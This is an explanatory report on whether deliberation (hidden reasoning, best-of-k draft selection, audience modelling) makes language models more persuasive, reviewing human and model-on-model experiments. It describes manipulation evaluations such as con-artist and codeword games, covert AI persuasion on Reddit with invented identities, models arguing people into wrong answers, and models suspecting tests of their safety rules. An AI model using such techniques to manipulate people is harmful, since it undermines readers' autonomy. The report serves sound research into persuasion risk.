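# Does deliberation before answering make language models more persuasive?

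## How persuasion is measured and what deliberation means

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that have learned to write from vast amounts of text. In experiments since the early 2020s, messages written by these models have changed people's minds about politics, health and other subjects, sometimes by ten points or more on a hundred-point scale of agreement.

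Earlier language models began writing their reply at once. Many current models first write out intermediate reasoning, which the user may never see. The software around a model can also have it write a dozen replies and send only one. These methods help a great deal with mathematics and programming, but it is less clear that they make a message more persuasive.

In this report, deliberation means any extra computation that a model does on a message before sending it. The model can work through an argument privately, write several drafts and pick one, or estimate what a particular reader believes and fears. Each process could fail for different reasons, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others. Whether deliberation makes a model more persuasive therefore depends on which process it uses.

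### The standard experiment

The usual test of a persuasive message is a randomised experiment. Researchers recruit people online and ask how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which reads a persuasive message or talks with a persuasive chatbot, or a control group, which does neither. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They defined the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation.

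Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre". Half of them (the treatment group) then talk with a chatbot that argues for the ban, and the other half (the control group) talk with a chatbot about gardening. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. The treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, so the persuasive effect is 61 minus 52, or 9 percentage points. The treatment group rose by 11 points, but the control group shows that 2 of those would have come anyway, perhaps because people think again when asked the same question twice.

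The gardening chat is an active control because it gives the second group the same time with a chatbot and leaves out only the persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used an active control and included each person's first answer in the statistical model. Including the first answer reduces noise, because people who start out in favour mostly end up in favour, but it isn't strictly necessary, since random assignment already makes the groups comparable.

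To study deliberation, researchers need a second treatment group. Suppose its members talk with the same chatbot with its private reasoning switched on, and they end at 62. The persuasive effect is then 10 points, so reasoning added 1 point. Researchers studying deliberation want to measure this 1-point difference, which takes a far larger sample to detect than the 9-point effect without reasoning.

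An average also doesn't show how opinion change is distributed, so a modest average effect can mean that most people barely moved and a minority moved a lot. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from the model. Of the 84 people they sorted by pattern of change, 44 moved by about 4 points on average, and the other 40 moved by about 44 points.

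Many studies compare a chatbot with a human persuader instead of a second chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a correction for small samples. The pooled g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.09. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and twelve estimates are too few to determine why.

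That result covers an earlier generation of models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and the search ended in May 2025. In experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of deliberation. Hölbling and colleagues recorded the model, format, subject and text length for each study, but not whether the model reasoned before it answered.

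### Attitudes, actions, ratings and simulated readers

Studies most often measure persuasion directly, as the change in people's stated opinions. Because this relies on self-report, participants may be saying what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues partly answers this concern. Five to ten months after the conversation, most of the models' effect had faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still detectable, and politeness towards a researcher seems unlikely to last that long.

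A second kind of study records what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions under their own names. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Larger effects on attitudes did not predict larger effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures.

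With so few conditions and some noise in each estimate, the analysis could have missed a moderate true correlation. The two outcomes also agreed on a larger contrast, since models beat professional fundraisers at both changing opinions and raising small donations. Even so, the eight strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on attitudes differed by a factor of more than ten. If deliberation works by finding a better strategy, it would therefore help less when the goal is a signature. Behavioural studies are also limited because participants, who were in a paid survey, gave up very little by signing a petition or donating part of a £1 bonus.

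Researchers can also measure persuasion by having people rate arguments, which is easier than measuring whether the arguments change minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes an OpenAI test in which models wrote replies in the style of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Contractors' ratings placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. The Zurich accounts also used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, so the gap between the two results does not prove that ratings understate persuasion.

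Communication researchers have long disputed whether ratings of a message track how persuasive it is. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. Critics reply that this correlation is across people, whereas ratings are used to choose between messages. Suppose trusting readers rate every message highly and change their minds easily, while suspicious readers do neither. Ratings and attitude change will then correlate even if message A gets better ratings and message B changes more minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* sets out this objection and cites newer evidence against it. Much later, the advertisements that people had rated as more persuasive had done more to put them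 off vaping. Ratings are probably a reasonable way to screen messages, but they are weak evidence that one version of a model is more persuasive than another when their ratings differ by a point.

The cheapest way to measure persuasion is with a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the audience and reports whether it has changed its mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this method on ChangeMyView, a forum where posters mark replies that changed their view. The study took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked eight models to judge each reply while playing the poster. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may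 come from the forum's labels, since a poster may leave a good reply unmarked after reading a similar one. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans, which suggests a shared bias. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded to new material.

Moore and colleagues found that a persuader's rank can depend heavily on which simulated persuadee it faces. They included a trivial persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Against two simulated persuadees that were ordinary language models with a prompt, it ranked first of six with one and second with the other, ahead of most of the leading commercial models. It ranked last against a third, which kept explicit probabilities for a set of linked beliefs. Simulated persuadees can help sort thousands of drafts before a human trial, but a gain that appears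 only with them may be an artifact of the simulator.

### Three kinds of deliberation

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a model uses to answer a prompt, as distinct from the computation used to train it. It takes several forms, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating them as a single quantity because they differ in structure, in the resources they use and in how they fail.

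Private reasoning is text that a model writes before its reply and doesn't include in it. A reasoning model is one trained to do this, and some have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call this internal scaling because the model determines how long to reason. A model arguing for a car ban might use private reasoning to list likely objections and choose which to answer first.

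In drafting and choosing, also called best-of-k selection, the model writes k complete messages and a scorer picks one. In a variant, the model revises one draft repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues break the success of the parallel method into coverage, which is the chance that at least one candidate is right, and how well the selection step picks it out. A persuasive message has no right answer to check against, so the scorer has to predict the message's effect on a reader, and the method's success depends almost entirely on how accurate that prediction is.

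Audience modelling means estimating what a reader knows, believes or wants, and writing to suit. The model may start from facts it already has, such as the reader's age or party, which is called personalisation. Or it may have to ask questions, draw inferences and plan around the answers, which researchers call "planning theory of mind". Audience modelling can happen during private reasoning or guide the choice between drafts, so it differs from those methods more in purpose than in mechanism. Persuading a reader doesn't prove that a model used audience modelling, because, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out, an open-ended persuasion task allows several routes to success, including stock rhetoric.

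A model may also be more persuasive because it is larger, was trained to persuade, or writes longer messages. These causes are easy to confuse with deliberation but are distinct from it in principle. A larger model has more parameters and does more computation for every word, whether or not it deliberates first. Persuasion training changes a model's parameters before any conversation starts, and a longer message gives the reader more to read.

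In real systems, deliberation can be hard to separate from training and model size. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a scorer chose the one to send. With this drafting and choosing, the persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Part of the gain may be due to model size, because the scorer was a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The scorer had also learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies changed opinions, and the experimenters classed the method as training. It counts as deliberation here because the small model's parameters did not change for this step and the extra work happened during the conversation, but the trained scorer was an essential part of it.

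Reasoning that the audience can read is a borderline case, because it becomes part of the message and makes it longer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models try to persuade other models. Persuaders succeeded 65.8% of the time when they sent their reasoning along with their argument, compared with 46.3% without it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length still gave 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion many times gave 70.9%, so the audience in this study responded mostly to length.

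### Why deliberation might help

The argument that deliberation should make messages more persuasive needs four premises, and there is a reason to doubt each.

1. *Some messages persuade much better than others.* In the 2025 experiments, a prompt to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found that most such choices matter little, with a typical correlation of about 0.10, and that the option that is better on average does not reliably win in a new case.
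2. *A model can predict which messages those are.* The trained scorer evidently could, to some extent, but models without such training did little better than chance on ChangeMyView.
3. *Extra computation finds them.* Developers train reasoning largely on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and no such check exists for whether a paragraph will change a stranger's mind.
4. *The gain survives in the message that the reader sees.* A good plan can still produce a muddled message, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that private reasoning sometimes left conflicting points in the final argument.

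The developers of DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, rewarded it for correct final answers, according to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). This kind of training strengthens habits of thought that lead to correct answers. Those habits may also help with persuasion, since finding the weak point in an argument is useful in both, but the reward doesn't ensure that they will. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that gains from longer deliberation depend on the task and the method of verification.

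For drafting and choosing, the first three premises fit into one formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true persuasive effects among the drafts, ρ the correlation between the scorer's predictions and those effects, and e(k) the expected highest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution. If predictions and effects are jointly normal, the expected gain over sending a random draft is

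gain = ρ × σ × e(k).

For 12 drafts, e(k) is about 1.63. With an invented σ of 2 points and ρ of 0.3, the gain is about 1 point. Going from 12 drafts to 100 raises e(k) only to about 2.51, and the gain to 1.5 points. If the drafts are all alike, or the scorer does no better than chance, selection gives no gain however many drafts there are. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which may explain why the same selection method added only 0.63 points on average to those models.

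People also plan what they will say, so human persuaders offer a rough comparison. The elite debaters who lost to AI had each spent about eight hours researching the issues. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from -0.5 to 2.5, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish the gain from zero. This was a before-and-after comparison without a randomised control group, and it tested general preparation more than the planning of individual messages. The reply times are still suggestive, because the debaters took about 95 seconds over each reply, while the AI that beat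 them began answering in under a second, which left little time for private reasoning.

### The experiment that would isolate the effect

A clean test of private reasoning would randomly assign human readers to a model with its thinking mode on, the same model with it off, or a control group. Both versions of the model would get the same instructions and issues, and the reasoning would stay hidden from readers. Readers would give their opinions at the start and end of the test. Ideally, some would also face a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition.

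Length needs special care, because a model that has reasoned may simply write more. Asking it to keep to a word count is not enough. When Hackenburg and colleagues wanted AI messages as short as the debaters', the models complied only loosely, so they reset the requested length each day with the rule

new target = (E - p × M) / (1 - p),

where E is the desired average, M the average so far, and p the share of the data already in. If the goal is 51 words and the first half of the messages averaged 60, the next target is (51 - 30) / 0.5, or 42 words.

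If reasoning makes a model more persuasive by turning up more facts, and those facts take up space, then matching response lengths with a strict word limit removes part of the effect under study. A good experiment would therefore compare responses both with and without matched lengths. The unrestricted comparison would show how thinking mode affects persuasion in practice, and the matched one would show whether any effect remains when the responses are equally long.

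The other kinds of deliberation need different comparisons. When a model writes several drafts and chooses one, the control should be a draft picked at random from the same set, so that only the method of choosing differs. When a model considers its audience, the control should be the same model given another person's profile, so that it has the same amount of information but the information is wrong for the reader.

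Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing private reasoning. They switched thinking on and off within the same models and compared hidden with visible reasoning. However, they measured persuasion only on language models, which the filler text showed had a strong bias toward longer text.

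## Private reasoning before the message

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes private notes on the task before it writes the message, so the notes influence the message. If the notes for an argument against cars in the city centre include the line "shopkeepers will worry about lost trade", the message is more likely to reassure shopkeepers.

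Models learn to reason before answering through training that rewards successful reasoning. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reports the company's safety tests of these models, describes the method as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the models' written reasoning). According to OpenAI, the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

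Reasoning can affect a persuadee in two ways. It can change the message, and it can itself become something for the persuadee to read. If R is the share of persuadees who change their answer, the two effects are:

effect of private reasoning = R(message written after reasoning, reasoning hidden) - R(message written without reasoning)

effect of visible reasoning = R(reasoning and message both shown) - R(message written after reasoning, reasoning hidden)

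Commercial products differ in how much of the reasoning they show. ChatGPT and Gemini show users a shortened version, and some APIs give only the number of reasoning tokens. A campaign that uses a model to write to voters would normally send only the finished message, so the first effect matters more for persuasion in practice.

### Models persuading models

Zhao and colleagues measured both effects, using language models as persuaders and persuadees. They tested seven models from six developers, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion for DeepSeek-R1. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B with thinking mode on and with it off, which brought the total to ten versions. These versions tried to persuade one another in pairs.

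Most of the results come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The experimenters kept only the questions that the persuadee had first answered correctly. They told the persuader to assume that a particular wrong answer was true and to convince others of it. In one case, the persuader had to argue that most influenza pandemics come from humans, not from pigs, wild birds or bats. It argued that a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic, and the persuadee accepted this. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which the persuadee switched to the wrong answer the persuader defended.

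With the reasoning hidden, thinking mode lowered the average persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. The mean change is a drop of about 3 points, but because even the direction of the effect varied across the three models, these results are a poor guide to how thinking mode would affect another model.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning left conflicting points in some arguments, and the task makes this likely. A persuader's private reasoning may well show that the answer it has to defend is wrong, and signs of this can appear in the message even though the persuader was told to assume the answer is true. An argument for a car ban doesn't have this problem, because there is no established correct answer to whether cars should be banned.

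The study's opinion tasks come closer to ordinary persuasion. They used 1,000 claims on which a model could support, oppose or stay neutral, and the persuader tried to shift it by one step. In a supplementary check on some pairs of models, the persuadee instead rated its support from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues expressed the change as a fraction of the distance to the persuader's target, so that 0 means no movement and 1 means complete success. Hunyuan-7B scored as follows:

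| Persuadee | Hunyuan-7B persuading, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B persuading, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking on | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Thinking mode made almost no difference here, but this is weak evidence that it never does. Hunyuan-7B's persuasion rate also changed the least of any model's on MMLU, and scores around 0.9 leave little room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues don't state whether the persuadees saw the reasoning in this check, so the scores may combine the effect of reasoning first with the effect of showing that reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 against the same persuadees, lower than Hunyuan-7B in every case.

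Thinking mode had a more consistent effect on the persuadee. On MMLU, a persuadee with thinking mode on was 3.4 points harder to persuade when the persuader's reasoning was hidden, and 10.4 points harder when it was visible. On the opinion claims, Qwen2.5-7B moved Hunyuan-7B by 0.87 of the possible distance with Hunyuan's thinking mode off, and by 0.53 with it on. A persuader's score in such a test therefore depends partly on whether the persuadee's thinking mode is on.

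### What visible reasoning added

On MMLU, showing the persuader's reasoning to the persuadee raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points. The filler and repetition tests help explain this gain. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests and two other substitutions on a single pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B in thinking mode as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee.

| Text shown with the argument | Persuasion rate |
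|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan-7B's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding tokens, meaningless symbols that programmers use to bring texts to equal length, produced 16.0 of the 19.5 points that the real reasoning added, or about four fifths. The content of the reasoning still had some effect, because Gemini's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning at all. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory content. Gemini's own persuasion rate also fell more in thinking mode than any other model's, so its reasoning may have contained more doubts about the wrong answer.

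In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the added text while keeping its type the same:

| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Length alone has a clear effect, since adding 1,000 padding tokens raised the rate by more than 21 points. But length can't explain the bottom row, where 20 tokens of the conclusion raised the rate about as much as several hundred tokens of padding. Restating the conclusion evidently helped by itself.

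In a further test, Zhao and colleagues held the total length at 362 tokens, the average length of Hunyuan's real reasoning. They inserted the conclusion between one and ten times and filled the rest with padding. The rate was 73% to 74% with one statement, whether it came at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the same with ten. These figures suggest that a single extra statement of the conclusion produced the whole gain and further repetition added nothing, although Zhao and colleagues describe repetition as a cause of persuasion.

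Measurements of attention inside the persuadee fit this account. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, each token of the conclusion received about twenty times as much attention as each token of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues caution that attention weights don't prove what caused an answer.

### Human readers

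None of these figures can be used to estimate the effect on people. A person who received an argument with 362 random tokens attached would think something had broken, and would hardly find the argument more convincing. The persuadees also worked under unusual conditions. On MMLU they had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, and the correct answer was always A and the persuader's always D. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two letters, the pattern of differences between models held, but the persuasion rates changed. Most importantly, the persuadees gave up facts they had just stated correctly, which is different from changing one's mind about a policy.

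One experiment with people does test visible reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 participants played hiring managers. For each job candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision, with a small payment for each correct final decision. A random third saw only a sign that the AI was thinking, another third saw brief reasoning, and the rest saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument.

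In the first twenty rounds, people agreed with the AI in 88.7% of final decisions without visible reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In the next twenty, participants also had a score for the candidate's personality that they knew the AI lacked, and agreement was 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Visible reasoning added between 1 and 4 points, compared with 21 for the simulated persuadees. Extensive reasoning added less than 1 point over brief reasoning, whereas the simulated persuadees kept responding to more text.

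Hiring advice differs from political persuasion, and the two are measured differently. Agreement in the hiring task includes cases where the participant had already reached the same decision as the AI, so the effect on people who initially disagreed could be larger than 4 points. Still, the experiment gives no sign that people respond to the sheer amount of reasoning the way Qwen2.5-7B did.

People are also poor at checking the reasoning they see. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this by showing participants deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and many who missed a flaw still reported high trust. If visible reasoning makes people agree more, the quality of that reasoning may matter little.

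A search of preprints found no experiment that varied thinking mode or reasoning effort within one model and measured how well it persuaded people, though a journal article or company report outside that search may contain one. The human studies that include reasoning models make other comparisons. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, for example, o3 persuaded 66% of its human targets in one experiment, compared with 45% for human persuaders. This shows that a reasoning model can persuade well, but not that reasoning was the cause. The AI that beat the elite debaters replied almost instantly, which suggests that strong persuasion doesn't require long private reasoning.

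### Comparing reasoning models with other models

The next best evidence compares reasoning models with different models that answer directly. OpenAI made several such comparisons in early 2025 for its system cards. The main one was its ChangeMyView test, and OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes the procedure:

1. OpenAI collected existing posts from the forum, together with persuasive replies by human users.
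2. It prompted each model to write a reply that would change the poster's mind.
3. Human evaluators read the post and one reply, either human or AI-written, and graded its persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. From 3,000 such evaluations, OpenAI calculated the probability that a random reply from the model had a higher grade than a random human reply.

OpenAI calls this probability a percentile. GPT-4o, which answers directly, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and so did the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's *deep research system card* gives the same range for all the models tested. Deep research is a system that browses the web and writes long reports. It is built on a reasoning model and uses far more computation per answer than GPT-4o.

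If reasoning had made the models' replies far more persuasive, this test would probably have shown it, but it could easily have missed a moderate gain because the range is wide. If grades follow a normal curve with the same spread for humans and models, a model at the 80th percentile leads the average human reply by 1.19 standard deviations, and a model at the 90th leads by 1.81. Two models within the range could therefore differ by 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large difference in most research on persuasion.

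A second test compared OpenAI's models directly. People saw two short political messages, written from the same prompt and for the same side, and chose the one they found more persuasive. They preferred o1's message to GPT-4o's in 53.3% of cases, where no difference would give 50%. On the same normal-curve assumption, that is a lead of about 0.12 standard deviations. The other reasoning model, o3-mini, did worse than GPT-4o.

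OpenAI also ran two games in which GPT-4o played the person being manipulated. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist trying to get money from a target that has $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to make the target say a secret codeword without noticing. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* compares GPT-4.5, a large model that answers directly, with deep research, a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, against 36% for deep research, but deep research took a larger share of the available money. GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%, while o3-mini, another reasoning model, reached 62% in OpenAI's earlier test. The two reasoning models differed from each other nearly as much as GPT-4.5 and deep research did.

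Several things besides reasoning could produce or hide a difference in these tests:

- *Training.* OpenAI trained GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini differently, and any of the differences could affect how they write. A model that spent its training on mathematics might produce duller prose, which would offset a gain from better planning.
- *Size and knowledge.* OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes. The name o3-mini marks it as a small model, so its loss to GPT-4o may reflect what it knows and not how it reasons.
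- *Versions.* The o3-mini in the two human-rated tests was a near-final version, and its opponent in the political test was the latest GPT-4o then in public use.
- *Length and style.* The evaluators saw whatever each model wrote, so a longer or better organised reply could earn a higher grade without a better argument.
- *The measure.* The evaluators graded replies to other people's posts. Nobody recorded whether their own opinions had changed.

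These confounds could favor either model, so the near-tie between o1 and GPT-4o doesn't show that reasoning has no effect. It is evidence against a very large effect, unless some disadvantage of o1 cancelled it out. The models are also nearly two years old. By April 2025, OpenAI no longer included persuasion among the risk categories it tracked for o3 and o4-mini.

### Honesty, hedging and refusal

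Reasoning might even make a model less persuasive, because a model that thinks longer could drop a misleading claim, add qualifications or decline to argue. There is evidence that models drop misleading claims when they think longer, but it doesn't come from persuasion tasks.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers measured which option each model favoured when it had to answer at once and after it had written 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. They tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, and Gemini 3 Flash at three levels of reasoning.

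Without reasoning, the open models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made the honest option more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount hardly mattered. Studies have found that people, by contrast, are more honest under time pressure.

Yuan and colleagues propose that reasoning makes models more honest partly by disturbing their answers, which tends to change deceptive answers but leave honest ones in place. To test whether reasoning helped the models find good arguments for honesty, they gave another model the reasoning without the final decision and asked it to predict the outcome. It was right about 97% of the time when the outcome was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons.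 Deceptive answers were also less stable. They flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse when the researchers reworded the dilemma, generated a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal activity.

The consequences for a persuader are uncertain, because the models in this study were choosing what to recommend, whereas a persuader is assigned a side to defend. Reasoning can serve an assigned goal even when the goal is dishonest. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to lie wrote more reasoning than models told to tell the truth. In some of the extra text, the models checked that their chosen answer was false, as instructed. In other parts, they questioned whether the instruction was a test of their safety rules.

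A model could also become more honest without becoming much less persuasive. In the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. This suggests that a model that stopped making false claims would be less persuasive only if it couldn't find enough true ones to replace them. Finding enough may be easy when arguing for a well-researched policy but hard when arguing for a conspiracy theory.

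A model that has just listed the objections to its case may also hedge more, which could make its message less persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that its AI persuaders hedged less than people did and expressed more conviction, and suggested that this contributed to their advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also found less hedging in AI messages, but the AI used fewer words of strong conviction too, and its advantage remained when they adjusted for both. These findings make it less likely that a few extra qualifications would matter much, but they don't show whether reasoning adds any, because neither study compared the same model with and without reasoning.

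Refusals could matter more. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its safety policies before they respond to a risky request, so refusals could plausibly begin in private reasoning. Zhao and colleagues left o4-mini out of their opinion tasks because it refused to answer many of the questions. They had no version of o4-mini without reasoning to compare it with, so the refusals may come from its other safety training. But OpenAI found that deep research did not refuse on ChangeMyView, perhaps because answering a forum post looks harmless.

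A small rise in refusals can cancel a real improvement in the messages. If a model refuses in a fraction q of conversations, and a refusal changes nobody's mind, then

average persuasive effect = (1 - q) × effect when the model argues.

Suppose reasoning raises the effect of the arguments from 10 points to 11, but also raises refusals from zero to 10%. The average effect is 0.9 × 11, or 9.9 points, so reasoning appears to have made almost no difference. An experiment on thinking mode would need to report refusals separately, because someone who finds a way around them would get the full 11-point effect.

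## Writing several drafts and choosing one

Best-of-k selection chooses among finished drafts, whereas a thinking mode does its extra work before the message is written. The evidence on selection is better than the evidence on private reasoning, because a large experiment compared how well the same models persuaded people with and without selection.

### How selection works

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Selection takes advantage of this in three steps:

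1. The model writes k replies to the same conversation.
2. A scorer reads the conversation and each reply, and predicts how far that reply would move the persuadee.
3. The software sends the reply with the highest score and discards the rest. In a longer conversation, it repeats all three steps at every turn.

The scorer is usually another language model, but it can be a person. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, from the Stanford Department of Sociology, describes experiments from late 2022 in which some participants read messages that people had picked from a set written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

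Suppose a model writes four drafts in favour of a car ban:

| Draft | Main argument | True effect | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleaner air | 7 | 8 |
| B | Safer streets for children | 12 | 9 |
| C | More trade for shops | 10 | 11 |
| D | Quieter evenings | 7 | 6 |

Sending a random draft would have an average effect of 9 points. The scorer rates draft C highest, so selection gains 1 point over that average, while a perfect scorer would have chosen B and gained 3.

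### The arithmetic of choosing

The formula from the first section is gain = ρ × σ × e(k), where e(k) is the average number of standard deviations by which the winning draft's score exceeds the mean score. Only a fraction ρ of that lead carries over to the true effect, where ρ is the correlation between the scorer's scores and the true effects. Multiplying by σ, the spread of the true effects, converts the result into percentage points.

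| Drafts (k) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(k) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

After the first dozen or so drafts, better scoring improves the result far more than extra drafts do. In the first section's example, with a σ of 2 points and a ρ of 0.3, 12 drafts gained about 1 point. Twenty drafts would gain only 1.1, whereas a better scorer with a ρ of 0.6 would gain almost 2 points from the original 12. To match that with the weaker scorer, the model would have to write more than 1,000 drafts.

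The formula idealises the case of a single message. In a conversation, each reply affects what the persuadee says next, so the gains from several turns may add up or overlap. The formula also assumes that the scorer is as accurate on the drafts it scores highest as on ordinary ones. With hundreds of drafts, one may well get the top score because of a flaw in the scorer.

### A scorer trained on human conversations

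The main evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Their scorer was a reward model based on GPT-4o. They cut off the 56,283 earlier conversations at successive turns and trained the model to predict the persuadee's final opinion from each partial conversation. It also learned to predict the persuadee's next message, whether they gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they later rated the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

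The scorer chose one of 12 replies per turn in the second experiment and one of 20 in the third. In the comparison groups, the same models sent the first reply they wrote, which is equivalent to picking a draft at random. The figures below are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | Replies per turn | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
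| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | -0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | -0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

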